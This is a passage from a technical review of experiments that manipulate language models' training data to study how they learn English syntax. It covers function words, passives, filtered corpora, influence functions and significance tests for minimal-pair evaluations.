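The test pairs had to change along with the corpora. In the version without function words, the correct sentence "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him" becomes "brian thought rebecca criticizing him", and the incorrect one, which ends in "himself", becomes "brian thought rebecca criticizing himself". Such changes make some pairs unusable. For example, "that chair" and "those chair" both become "chair". Yang and colleagues therefore dropped 13 of BLiMP's 67 sets, in which the correct answer depends on a function word, and every pair whose two sentences became identical.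 If a pair was unusable in one version, they removed it from all versions so that every model was tested on the same underlying pairs.

Models trained on natural English had the highest accuracy. Removing function words lowered accuracy by 12 points, about half of the natural models' 22.7-point margin over chance. The 5-gram models stayed between 52.8% and 56.1% in every version, so short word sequences cannot explain the differences between the Transformers.

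The loss was also selective. Without function words, accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 68.5% to 54.0%, close to chance, while accuracy on the agreement of words like "herself" stayed at 94.8%. Accuracy fell most on irregular verb forms, from 89.7% to 59.1%, but this drop is hard to interpret because the supposedly wrong form is correct in the altered language. These pairs contrast forms like "broke" and "broken", and deleting function words turns "she had broken it" into "she broken it" throughout the training text.

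Yang and colleagues describe a Goldilocks effect, in which function words must be few enough for each to be frequent but varied enough to be informative. The evidence that there can be too many is fairly good, since models did significantly worse with about 1,200 function words than with natural English in a mixed-effects analysis. The evidence that there can be too few is weaker, because accuracy with five function words was only 1.8 points lower than with natural English, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.08).

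They also conclude that a reliable association between function words and kinds of phrase matters more than the words' frequency or position, because the two versions that destroyed this association lost more than 5 points and the version that displaced the words lost 3. This ranking is less certain than the finding that each property matters, because the alterations differ in strength. Displacement moved only 55% of the function words, while shuffling affected the identity of all of them.

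A model might do badly on the pairs because it never learned its own version of English. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had each model pick the sentence from its own version out of seven alternatives. Five of the seven groups of models chose correctly at least 96% of the time. The models with shuffled identities scored 16%, close to the 14% expected from guessing, and those with about 1,200 invented words scored 6%. The 16% is hard to interpret, because training on random function words gives a model little basis for favouring one arrangement over another. The models with five function words had the best score, 99%, but were not the most accurate on grammar, which is another reason not to use fit to the corpus as a measure of grammatical learning.

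### Deleting and masking function words at test time

To test whether the trained models also rely on function words, Yang and colleagues ran two test-time ablations on the models that had seen function words in training. In the first, they deleted the function words from the test sentences. In the second, they kept the words but blocked the model's attention to and from them. Attention is how a Transformer passes information between words.

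Deletion lowered accuracy more than masking did. Yang and colleagues infer that the positions of function words are useful even when their identities are hidden. But deletion may also lower accuracy more because it makes the input less familiar.

Comparing models that underwent the same deletion is more informative. The models trained on natural English lost the most accuracy, and those trained on shuffled function words or on function words chosen by the next word lost the least. We would expect this if models learn to rely on function words only when the words are good guides to structure. The models that lost the least also had less to lose because they started at a lower accuracy (about 67%), which may account for part of the difference.

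The masking results are weaker. The models with about 1,200 invented function words had the largest average drop, but the drop was not statistically significant, which suggests it varied a lot between runs.

Yang and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, which each calculate how much information to take from every other word. In the natural models, a few heads accounted for most of the attention to function words, while in most altered versions the attention was spread over more heads. Their figures do not support their description of the natural pattern as stable across seeds. The spread, measured as entropy, was 2.05, 2.47 and 3.71 bits in the three natural runs, and the third value is higher than those of three altered versions with the same seed.

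The deletion test is the most useful addition to the training experiment. It indicates that models trained on natural English still depend on function words after training, so these words do more than help the model early in training.

### Verbs that resist the passive

A cue can also be a pattern in how people use a word. Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, studied how a learner could learn that some English verbs generally can't be used in the passive. "The meeting lasted one hour" is fine, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. The fact that speakers have never heard the second sentence doesn't fully explain why they reject it, because they have probably never heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, and they accept it.

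Linguists have proposed two kinds of indirect evidence, frequency and meaning. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, a learner who often sees a verb in the active but hardly ever in the passive concludes that the passive is wrong. According to the affectedness hypothesis, a verb allows the passive if its object undergoes a change, as a cup does when it is dropped. The two hypotheses are hard to separate using ordinary text, because verbs that do not affect their objects are also rare in the passive.

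Leong and Linzen measured how much a model disfavours a verb's passive with the passive drop:

passive drop = S(passive sentence) − S(active sentence)

The passive drop is usually positive, even for verbs like "drop" that passivize easily, because the passive sentence contains extra words. The informative comparison is therefore a difference in differences, between the passive drops of different verbs or of the same verb in models trained on different corpora.

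They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 100 million words of web text, about as many words as an English speaker encounters by adolescence, using five random seeds per corpus. On the unaltered corpus, the models' passive drops for 28 verbs correlated at 0.91 with the drops in people's ratings. For an older collection of 475 verbs, the correlation was only 0.42, partly because the human ratings in that collection were less consistent.

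To test the role of frequency, Leong and Linzen altered the training corpus so that a verb that passivizes easily had the same ratio of active to passive sentences as one that does not. They did this for four verbs, matching each to "last", "cost" and "resemble" in turn. In the original corpus, "drop" occurred in 3,279 active sentences with an object and 1,146 passive ones, while "last" occurred in 723 active and 4 passive sentences, a ratio of about 181 to 1. To match this ratio, they kept 3,253 active and 18 passive sentences with "drop" and deleted the rest. They trained 60 models on the twelve altered corpora, and each model took two days to train.

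The passive drop of the altered verb rose by 2 to 4 points on the models' logarithmic scale in all twelve corpora. The passive drops of other verbs did not change significantly, so the slightly smaller corpus did not cause the increase. But the altered verbs almost never became as resistant to the passive as the verbs they were meant to imitate, so frequency cannot be the only evidence the models use.

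To test the role of meaning, Leong and Linzen did the reverse and put "last", "cost" and "resemble" into active sentences that had contained verbs like "drop". One altered sentence describes a pilot who "lasted" a bomb into the water. They deleted an equal number of each verb's original active sentences to keep its frequency constant. The passive drop fell by 1.25 points on average when they replaced 30% of these sentences and by 2.53 points when they replaced 70%, compared with less than 0.2 points for verbs they left alone.

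The effect was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but absent for "last". Leong and Linzen point out that only 13% of the uses of "last" were in active sentences with an object, so even the larger replacement changed only about 9% of its occurrences.

In an earlier version of the study, Leong and Linzen (2024) found an effect of frequency but not of meaning (p = 0.34). Of the three verbs they used, "last", "require" and "take", only "last" responded to the change of meaning. Unlike the later version, the earlier one allowed replacements in sentences without an object and kept all of the verb's original sentences, so the verb became more frequent in the active. Under the entrenchment hypothesis, this increase should have worked against the effect of meaning. "Last" responded under this procedure but not the later one, so the result for a single verb evidently depends on details of the editing.

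The 2026 study added an experiment with an invented verb, which has no history in the corpus. Leong and Linzen inserted it into up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. In some corpora, these sentences described events that change the object ("The thief robbed the jewelry store", with the invented verb in place of "robbed"), and in others they did not ("The dog feared the sound of thunder"). The verb's passive drop grew with the number of active sentences, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts.

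The affectedness hypothesis predicts a smaller passive drop for the verb that appeared in sentences like the one about the thief. The models had a larger one (p = 0.049), which is evidence against the hypothesis. Leong and Linzen count this result as support for an effect of meaning, and their general discussion describes it as if it went in the predicted direction. The result may be an artefact, because they tested each group of models only on the kind of sentence it had seen in training.

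Leong and Linzen conclude that frequency and meaning contribute independently. The evidence for frequency is strong, since the effect appeared in all twelve altered corpora and again with the invented verb. The evidence for meaning comes from two of the three verbs in one experiment.

### When other cues change too

Changing one property of a corpus nearly always changes others. In the function-word study, reducing the inventory to five words lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 68.5% to 58.9%, but raised accuracy on filler-gap dependencies from 65.9% to 72.5%. Yang and colleagues explain that fillers are function words, so a smaller inventory simplifies the link between filler and gap. If so, the change removed information about agreement but made filler-gap dependencies easier to learn, and the overall accuracy of 70.9% averages these opposite effects.

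Their explanation is doubtful, however, because their list of 116 function words includes "that" but not "who" or "what". The test pairs may be the cause. Some of BLiMP's filler-gap pairs, like the one about Danielle and Chad, contrast "that" with a question word. In the study's example of the five-word version, "that" becomes "the", which stands in for all determiners. A pair that contrasted "that" with "who" would then contrast "the" with "who", which may be easier.

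Deletion creates a similar problem. Without "that", one sentence of such a pair is a word shorter than the other, and shorter sentences tend to have lower total surprisal. When the sentence with the question word is the correct one, this bias favours the wrong sentence. It may help explain why the models without function words scored 44.3% on filler-gap pairs, below chance. Pairs without function words would avoid these problems because they stay the same in every version, but few English sentences have no function words.

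Alterations can also differ in how much of the text they disturb. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) compared two cues to verb meaning, word order and the other words in the sentence. The researchers shuffled the words within sentences in one version of each corpus, and in the other they kept the order but replaced many nouns, adjectives and adverbs with others of the same type and similar frequency. The test pairs contrasted a suitable verb with an unsuitable one, as in "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" and the same sentence with "try" instead of "sit".

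Shuffling lowered accuracy more than replacement did in models trained on speech to children, and Padovani and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use syntax to learn what verbs mean. But the two effects are not directly comparable, because replacement changed only about 10% of the words in that corpus, while shuffling applied to every sentence. The study also found that shuffling did less harm to models trained on speech than to models trained on written text. Sentence length could contribute, since shuffling a short sentence destroys less order, and sentences averaged 4.6 words in the speech to children and about 20 in the written corpora.

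Researchers can avoid many of these side effects by generating the corpus themselves. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, asked whether the tendency of verbs to occur with particular subjects can help a model identify a verb's subject. Dogs are more likely to bark than couches, so the word choice in "the dog on the couch barks" is a cue that "dog" is the subject of "barks". They generated 12,000 sentences for each training run from 40 nouns and 40 verbs, and varied only how predictable a verb's subject was. The probability of a verb's r-th most common subject was proportional to 1/r^α. When α is 0, all the permitted subjects are equally likely, and when α is 1.4, the most common subject is about 2.6 times as likely as the second.

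All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, as in "the singer by the dancer sings", so the data fitted two rules equally well: the correct one, that the verb agrees with its subject, and the incorrect one, that it agrees with the nearest noun. In the hardest test pairs, the two rules predicted different verbs, and the noun-verb combinations were ones the model had never seen. An example is "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts" versus the same sentence ending in "hunt". Over ten runs per setting, accuracy on these pairs was nearly perfect when α was about 1.4 and poor when it was very low or very high. When subjects were unpredictable, nothing in the data indicated which noun the verb agreed with, and when they were highly predictable, the models learned specific combinations that did not extend to new words.

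In a collection of speech to children, the best-fitting value of α was 1.43, very close to the best value for the models. Hobbs and McCoy are cautious about this match because their sentences are far simpler than real speech and contain far fewer words. Their experiment shows that this cue can be enough to learn agreement when no sentence in the training data determines the correct rule, but not that children, or models trained on ordinary text, learn agreement this way.

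## Removing a construction from the training data

Deleting function words changes almost every sentence of a corpus but leaves its constructions in place. Researchers can also remove every sentence that contains the construction under test and leave the others unchanged. This tests whether a model can learn how the construction behaves from other sentences.

For the pair "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear", direct evidence consists of training sentences in which a prepositional phrase like "of lights" modifies the subject. Indirect evidence is any other sentence from which a learner could infer the right verb. "The sketch doesn't appear" shows that verbs agree with their subjects, and "She bought a sketch of lights" shows that "of lights" belongs to "sketch". A model that combines the two could assign "doesn't" a higher probability than "don't" without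 having seen a subject modified this way.

### Filtered corpus training

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, tested this on 15 phenomena from BLiMP. They started from about 3 million sentences of English Wikipedia (83 million tokens) and proceeded as follows:

1. Parse the corpus. A program called Stanza labels the grammatical relations in each sentence, for example that "sketch" is the subject of "appear" and that "lights" modifies "sketch".
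2. Filter it. A rule searches for the construction, here a subject noun modified by a prepositional phrase, and deletes every sentence that matches. This rule deleted 18.5% of the corpus. The rarest constructions made up about 0.01%.
3. Cut every filtered corpus, and the original, to 2.4 million sentences at random, so that the amount of text is nearly the same.
4. Train new models on each corpus, using several seeds.
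5. Subtract the accuracy of the models trained on the full corpus from the accuracy of those trained on the filtered one.

With 16 corpora, two kinds of network (LSTMs and Transformers) and five seeds, this required 160 models of about 67 million parameters.

Twelve of the filters delete a whole configuration. The other three delete it only when it contains particular words. For pairs like "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", the filter deletes sentences in which one of BLiMP's nouns follows "this", "that", "these" or "those". The model can still learn the rule from other nouns, and that "horses" is plural from other contexts.

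On the pairs that each filter targeted, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points in the Transformers and 5.4 in the LSTMs, but a few drops were much larger. Removing sentences in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject lowered accuracy on pairs like the one about the sketch by 23 points in the LSTMs and 8 in the Transformers. Another filter removed sentences in which "only" came before a polarity item, a word like "ever" or "anymore" that needs a negative or similar context. Accuracy on its target pairs fell by 29 points in the Transformers and 7 in the LSTMs. Patil and colleagues conclude that models can usually learn a construction from indirect evidence.

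However, accuracy understates the effect of filtering. Patil and colleagues also found that filtering moved the surprisal differences of individual pairs towards zero. A small fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the direct evidence mattered a good deal but the model's surprisal differences were large before filtering.

Some small falls in accuracy are also uninformative because the models had not learned the construction from any kind of evidence, even before filtering. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rescored the published Transformers that Patil and colleagues had trained on the full corpus. The models did no better than chance, scoring 33% on polarity items in questions ("Should I ever join?" against "I should ever join") and 47% on pairs like "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen". The filters for these two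 constructions also deleted only about 0.01% of the sentences, a few hundred in all, so there was very little direct evidence to remove.

### How filters leak

If a filter misses sentences that contain the construction, the models still have direct evidence, and the experiment makes indirect evidence look more useful than it is. A filter that deletes too much has the opposite effect, because it also removes indirect evidence. Patil and colleagues chose broad filters, preferring to lose some harmless sentences rather than miss ones that contain the construction.

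They checked their filters on BLiMP's sentences and caught 92% to 100% of them. But those sentences are short and built from templates, so they are easier to parse than ordinary text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked two of their filters on ordinary text by hand, using 100 candidate sentences for each. The filter for sentences like "There are few cars" caught 78% of the sentences it should have caught. The filter for questions like "Which girls ran?" caught 62%, and 38% of what it deleted did not contain the construction. Most misses came from corrupted text, such as text with missing spaces, that the parser could not analyse.

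The result can also depend on the parser version. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt Patil and colleagues' filters with a newer version of Stanza, the passive filter matched 4.3% of the corpus instead of 2.7%. They suggest that the difference came from the new parser or a small change in how they prepared the sentences.

Filters that search for words avoid parsing errors but delete much more text. Sindlinger and colleagues first tried parser-based filters for polarity items and for reflexives such as "himself", found them unreliable, and instead deleted every sentence containing one of these words. The resulting corpus contains no instance of "anymore", so a model trained on it lacks the word as well as the construction. This is a much more severe test than removing "ever" after "only" but leaving it after "not".

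### A rare phrase and invented words

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. The phrase is rare, so a model that handles it might have memorised examples. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained Transformers on 100 million words, with and without sentences containing this construction. Even the models that had never seen it learned it better than systematically altered versions of the phrase. After training more models on corpora with other changes, Misra and Mahowald attributed this to related constructions in the training data. They call this approach "controlled rearing".

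This is good evidence that a model can accept a phrase it has never seen for reasons beyond familiarity with the words. It does not show that direct evidence is unnecessary, since scoring a phrase above altered versions of it is an easier test than matching a model that has seen the phrase. Dai and colleagues add that the approach can only test sources of indirect evidence that the researcher has already thought of.

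*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) added sentences containing invented words to the training data instead of removing sentences. The direct evidence had the same form as the test sentences, such as "[new word] loves herself". The indirect evidence used more complicated sentences, such as "[new word] helping the child loves herself", which also show that the new word can go with "herself". The models learned from the direct evidence but failed to generalise from the indirect evidence.

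The two results are compatible because the tasks require different skills. Oba and colleagues show that models are poor at learning facts about an invented word from complicated sentences, when the inserted sentences are their only source for those facts. A model that has never seen "a beautiful five days" has still seen "beautiful", "five" and "days" thousands of times, so it only has to extend a familiar pattern to familiar words.

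### Child-sized corpora

The experiments described so far used more text than a small child hears, and mostly text written for adults. Yang and colleagues tested islands with child-sized corpora from which they had removed direct evidence. They also made a second version of each corpus by putting some of that evidence back at its natural rate, keeping the number of sentences the same. In these corpora, direct evidence makes up only about 0.2% of sentences for one kind of question and 0.07% for reflexives.

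The table shows the accuracy of their Transformers, averaged over three seeds. The yes-no question test compares correct sentences such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" with wrong ones that move the nearer verb, "did", to the front. The reflexive test compares sentences such as "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "The boy said the girl likes himself". The last row contrasts "When do you wanna laugh?" with the ungrammatical "Who do you wanna laugh?"

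| Phenomenon | 10M words, no direct evidence | 10M words, with direct evidence | 50M words, no direct evidence | 50M words, with direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 67.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Yes-no questions | 55.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 53.4% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 64.9% | 84.9% | 75.2% |

Direct evidence had no consistent effect, and the models trained without it scored above chance on every phenomenon. Yang and colleagues infer that Transformers can extract structural regularities from indirect evidence alone. This inference is reasonable for islands but too strong for yes-no questions, where 54% accuracy is barely better than guessing and training on five times as much text did not help. The models learned almost nothing about these questions with or without direct evidence.

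The largest differences are on "wanna", which is odd because the corpus contained no direct evidence for this contrast. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting other questions made questions with "wanna" relatively more common, but they deleted less than 0.3% of the sentences, which seems too few to matter. Chance variation between training runs is more likely, since the "wanna" scores of models trained on 30 million words without direct evidence had a standard deviation of almost 14 points across the three seeds.

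Yang and colleagues also define direct evidence more narrowly, counting a sentence only if it both supports the correct rule and contradicts a simpler rival, such as "move the first verb". An ordinary question like "Will the man leave?" stays in the corpus because it fits both rules. So "learning from indirect evidence" means something different in each study, depending on how much related text the filter leaves in the corpus.

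### Finding the indirect evidence

Filtering can show that indirect evidence exists but not which sentences provide it. Dai and colleagues searched for these sentences with influence functions, which estimate how much one training sentence affects a particular prediction of the trained model. Measuring the exact effects would require retraining the model 2.4 million times, leaving out a different sentence each time.

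The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of a sentence is a list with one number per model parameter, giving the rate at which the model's error on that sentence rises as the parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. If a training sentence and a test have similar gradients, a step that reduces the error on one also reduces it on the other. The estimated effect of removing sentence i on the test error is

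influence ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training sentence, q is the gradient of the test error, and N is the number of training sentences. If we ignore H and N, the formula multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results. In an invented model with two parameters and q = (1, 2), a training sentence with the gradient (3, 1) gets 3 + 2 = 5 and is helpful. One with (−2, 1) gets −2 + 2 = 0 and is irrelevant. H, the Hessian, describes how the training error curves around the final parameters, and it corrects for the model being more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. It is far too large to compute for 67 million parameters, so Dai and colleagues approximated it. They also divided by the size of the training sentence's gradient to stop unusual sentences from dominating the ranking.

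Minimal-pair accuracy cannot serve as the test error, because it jumps from wrong to right and has no useful gradient. They used a smooth substitute for each pair:

error = ln(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the surprisal difference in nats. The error is 0.007 when d is 5, 0.69 when d is 0, and about 5 when d is −5. Pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right therefore count most.

For each of the 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues used 300 to 460 pairs to rank the training sentences by influence and kept the other pairs for testing. They set aside every sentence that matched the phenomenon's filter, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. They repeated this for five models with different starting points, retraining each from its original starting point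 with the sentences in the same order. The table shows accuracy on the held-out pairs for seven phenomena.

| Example (wrong version in brackets) | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress (dresses) crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| There aren't many (all) lights darkening | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.4% | 4.4 |
| Carl cures those (that) horses | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 |
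| Carlos said that Lori helped him (himself) | 77.4% | 77.9% | 61.7% | 16.2 |
| Should I ever join? (I should ever join) | 31.0% | 33.0% | 3.7% | 29.3 |
| Only (Even) Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 41.9 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (criticized Karen) | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 44.4 |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon in all five models, by a median of about 12 points. A significance test across the models gives p = 1/32, the lowest value possible with five. Removing a phenomenon's influential sentences lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by a median of only 0.3. Among those other phenomena, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points within the same BLiMP category and 0.4 across categories.

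This is strong evidence that the chosen sentences affect accuracy on the pairs, but weaker evidence that they teach the grammatical rule. On two phenomena accuracy fell to 6.3% and 3.7%, so the retrained models strongly preferred the wrong sentence. If they had only lost their knowledge of the rule, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%. The method selects any sentence that favours the right string, even for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the held-out pairs come from the same templates as the pairs used to select sentences. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that when the models have not robustly learned a phenomenon, removing the sentences may only shift preferences about the templates. The results for determiners and for "him" and "himself" are easier to interpret, because accuracy stayed above chance.

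The influential sentences often resemble the test sentences in structure. For example, one influential sentence for a pair about patients who "didn't investigate themselves" is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Its reflexive also agrees with the subject, but the subject contains no relative clause. Dai and colleagues split each filter into its conditions and measured how many of the structural conditions a sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this comparison was possible, the influential sentences met these conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. Shared vocabulary explains much less. When the researchers instead removed the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test pairs, accuracy hardly changed for most phenomena.

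Some of this indirect evidence would count as direct under a broader definition. For example, one of the influential sentences for "those horses" and "that horses" is "It is not positioned to compete with those products". This sentence contains the agreement being tested, but the filter missed it because "products" is not on its list of nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the 60,000 sentences by hand, so the number of sentences the filter missed is unknown.

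Direct evidence was still more influential, sentence for sentence. For pairs like the one about the lights, it made up 1.2% of the corpus but 90% of the 100 most influential sentences and 15% of the top 60,000. Indirect evidence makes up most of the longer list because the corpus has far more of it. In the five phenomena with enough direct sentences to test, removing 60,000 of them did less harm than removing the influential indirect ones. But this comparison favours indirect evidence, because the direct sentences were sampled at random while the indirect ones were the most influential in the corpus.

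### Filtering billions of tokens

Sindlinger and colleagues filtered much larger corpora of openly licensed English, with up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the direct evidence for four phenomena. The test pairs were similar to "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" for reflexives, "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore" for polarity items, "There are few cars" and "There are all cars" for existential "there", and "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?" for questions. Each cell gives accuracy before and after filtering.

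| Training tokens | Reflexives | Polarity items | Existential "there" | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 58.1% → 61.7% | 34.0% → 18.0% | 91.7% → 68.5% | 21.8% → 12.6% |
| 130 million | 59.6% → 56.9% | 41.0% → 26.0% | 97.1% → 87.5% | 22.0% → 19.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 74.7% → 30.5% | 73.0% → 46.0% | 98.1% → 93.4% | 39.3% → 27.8% |
| 5.6 billion | 75.0% → 49.9% | 86.0% → 54.0% | 98.1% → 91.3% | 58.7% → 44.5% |

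With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lowered accuracy on polarity items from 86% to 54% and accuracy on reflexives to chance. Patil and colleagues found a much smaller average drop, about 5 points, with 83 million tokens. Most of the difference probably comes from the filters. Patil and colleagues removed polarity items from one kind of context at a time, while Sindlinger and colleagues removed the words altogether, and a model that has never seen "anymore" cannot learn from other text where it belongs. The larger drops therefore may not contradict the claim that indirect evidence is enough.

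Removing whole words from the training data also distorts results on minimal pairs. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered ones on BLiMP's pairs for polarity items, scoring 63% against 47% at 130 million tokens. Some of these pairs contrast "Many skateboards also roll" with "Many skateboards ever roll". A model that has never seen "ever" assigns it a tiny probability everywhere, so it favors the correct sentence without having learned anything about polarity items. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore replaced these pairs with 100 naturally occurring ones.

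The replacement pairs also have a problem, because the right sentence is usually longer, with an extra "not". Total surprisal is biased against the longer sentence and mean surprisal towards it, so neither gives a clean measure. On polarity items at 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell from 86% to 54% with total surprisal but only from 99% to 91% with mean surprisal. The fall in the average surprisal difference would be more informative, since a constant bias for or against the longer sentence would cancel when we compare the two models.

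Accuracy on the existential "there" pairs stayed at 91% after filtering. The model may have learned from indirect evidence, but Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that some relevant sentences leaked through the filter, and a rough calculation supports them. If the filter misses 22% of the relevant sentences, a filtered corpus of 5.6 billion tokens has as much direct evidence as an unfiltered one of about 1.2 billion. Their unfiltered model trained on only 68 million tokens scored 92%. Leaks matter more as the corpus grows, because even a small share of a huge corpus can be enough to learn from.

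Each figure in the table also comes from a single seed. The reflexive pairs come from a BLiMP set on which Dai and colleagues' five full-corpus models, which differed only in their starting point, had a standard deviation of 8 points. The rise of 3.6 points at 68 million tokens is well within that variation. The score of 30.5% at 1.3 billion tokens is hard to explain, since a model that has never seen a reflexive should do no worse than chance. The fall on polarity items is probably real, because it is between 15 and 32 points at every corpus size, but 100 pairs are too few to measure it precisely.

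This study mainly tested influence functions. Sindlinger and colleagues took pairs that the unfiltered model got right and the filtered one got wrong, and checked whether the most influential sentences contained the construction. In the largest model, using the best of three approximations, 86% of the top ten sentences contained it for existential "there", about half for questions and polarity items, and 30% for reflexives. A simple search for matching words reached 100% for reflexives. Many of the other influential sentences were related to the construction, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". These results make it plausible that Dai and colleagues found genuine indirect evidence, but also suggest that their lists contain a good deal of irrelevant text.

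### Adding the missing sentences

If a model fails on a construction because it has seen too few examples, adding some should help. Lan and colleagues found that adding 200 sentences helped with parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tried adding examples for the nine BLiMP sets on which a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million tokens of web text scored below chance.

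For each set, the researchers had a larger language model write short documents in many genres, each containing a sentence with the construction. They replaced 1% of the training text with these documents, which added only about 3,000 sentences with the construction. In a control condition, they replaced the 1% with synthetic text without a targeted construction.

| BLiMP set | Web text only | With random synthetic text | With targeted text |
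|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" and the position of "ever" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| Existential "there", second set | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| "That" or a question word, long distance | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| Polarity items in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Islands: clauses as subjects | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
| Islands: echo questions | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
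| Islands: coordinated clauses | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Scores on eight of the nine sets were 12 to 49 points higher than with web text alone. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scarce data, not the architecture, is the main reason for these failures. Adding more web text helped less. On the set with "It's herself who Karen criticized", the same model scored 36% after 10 billion tokens, and Llama-3-70B, trained on more than 15 trillion, scored 50%.

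Eight of the nine sets improved, but two of those eight stayed below 50%, and two others reached only about 52%, too close to chance to count as mastery. Random synthetic text also changed one score by 11 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain without several seeds.

The gains may also reflect familiarity with a sentence pattern instead of knowledge of a rule. About 30 examples raised accuracy on "It's herself who Karen criticized" from 37% to 72%. To choose between this sentence and "It's herself who criticized Karen", a model only has to learn that a noun tends to follow "herself who". Accuracy on the same phenomenon fell to 6.3% when Dai and colleagues removed the influential sentences. Because accuracy moved so far in both directions, the preference probably rests on a narrow pattern. Testing pairs with the same construction in a different frame would show whether the model had learned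 more.

The one set that did not improve contrasts sentences like "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" and "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed herself". Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the nearby noun "Alice" misleads the model and that it may need many more examples. Direct evidence for this set makes up only about 0.01% of the Wikipedia corpus. Yet when Dai and colleagues removed the influential indirect sentences, their models' accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so what these models had learned came largely from simpler sentences with reflexives. Adding more of those simpler sentences might work better than adding the construction itself, but neither study tried this.

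## Statistical tests for comparing conditions

A language model gives the same sentence the same surprisal every time, so repeating a measurement on one model adds no information. The uncertainty comes from the choice of items, since a different set of 50 sentences would have given a somewhat different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set that someone could have written. Statistical tests estimate how much of a result could be due to chance in that sampling.

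Each test starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the model picks the right sentence half the time. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A two-sided test counts extreme results in both directions, while a one-sided test counts only those in the predicted direction, which usually halves the p-value. Two-sided tests are safer for ablations because removing a cue sometimes raises accuracy.

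The right test depends on the question and on what the researcher records for each item:

| Question | Data for each item | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Is accuracy above chance? | Right or wrong | Exact binomial test |
| Is the average surprisal difference positive? | Difference in bits | One-sample t-test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Does an ablation change accuracy on the same items? | Right or wrong, with and without the cue | Exact McNemar test |
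| Does it change the size of the difference? | Change in bits | Paired t-test or mixed-effects model |
| Does it hurt one phenomenon more than another? | Change in bits, and the phenomenon | Test of the interaction |

### Accuracy against chance

Guessing on 50 pairs is like tossing a fair coin 50 times. The sign language system of Karabüklü and colleagues chose the right translation for 34 of the 50 conditionals marked only by the face or body. The probability of 34 or more heads is 0.0077. The probability of 16 or fewer is the same, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.015.

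A p-value of 0.015 is significant as a single test, but the study has 11 sets of pairs. A model that guessed on all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is 0.05 / 11 = 0.0045, which 0.015 does not meet. The system's accuracy on classifiers is lower, at 63%, but that result has a p-value of about 0.002, which meets the threshold because there are 150 classifier videos.

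A confidence interval shows how precise the accuracy is. Miller calculates the standard error of an accuracy a on n items as

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / n)

If a model is correct on 68% of 50 items, the standard error of its accuracy is 6.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from 55% to 81%. The data are therefore consistent with a model that does barely better than guessing and with one that handles most conditionals.

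A significant result shows only that accuracy differs from 50%, not why it does. For example, the system's 97% accuracy on statements reflects its default preference, but it would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons.

### The average difference

A one-sample t-test divides the average surprisal difference by its standard error:

t = mean / (SD / √n)

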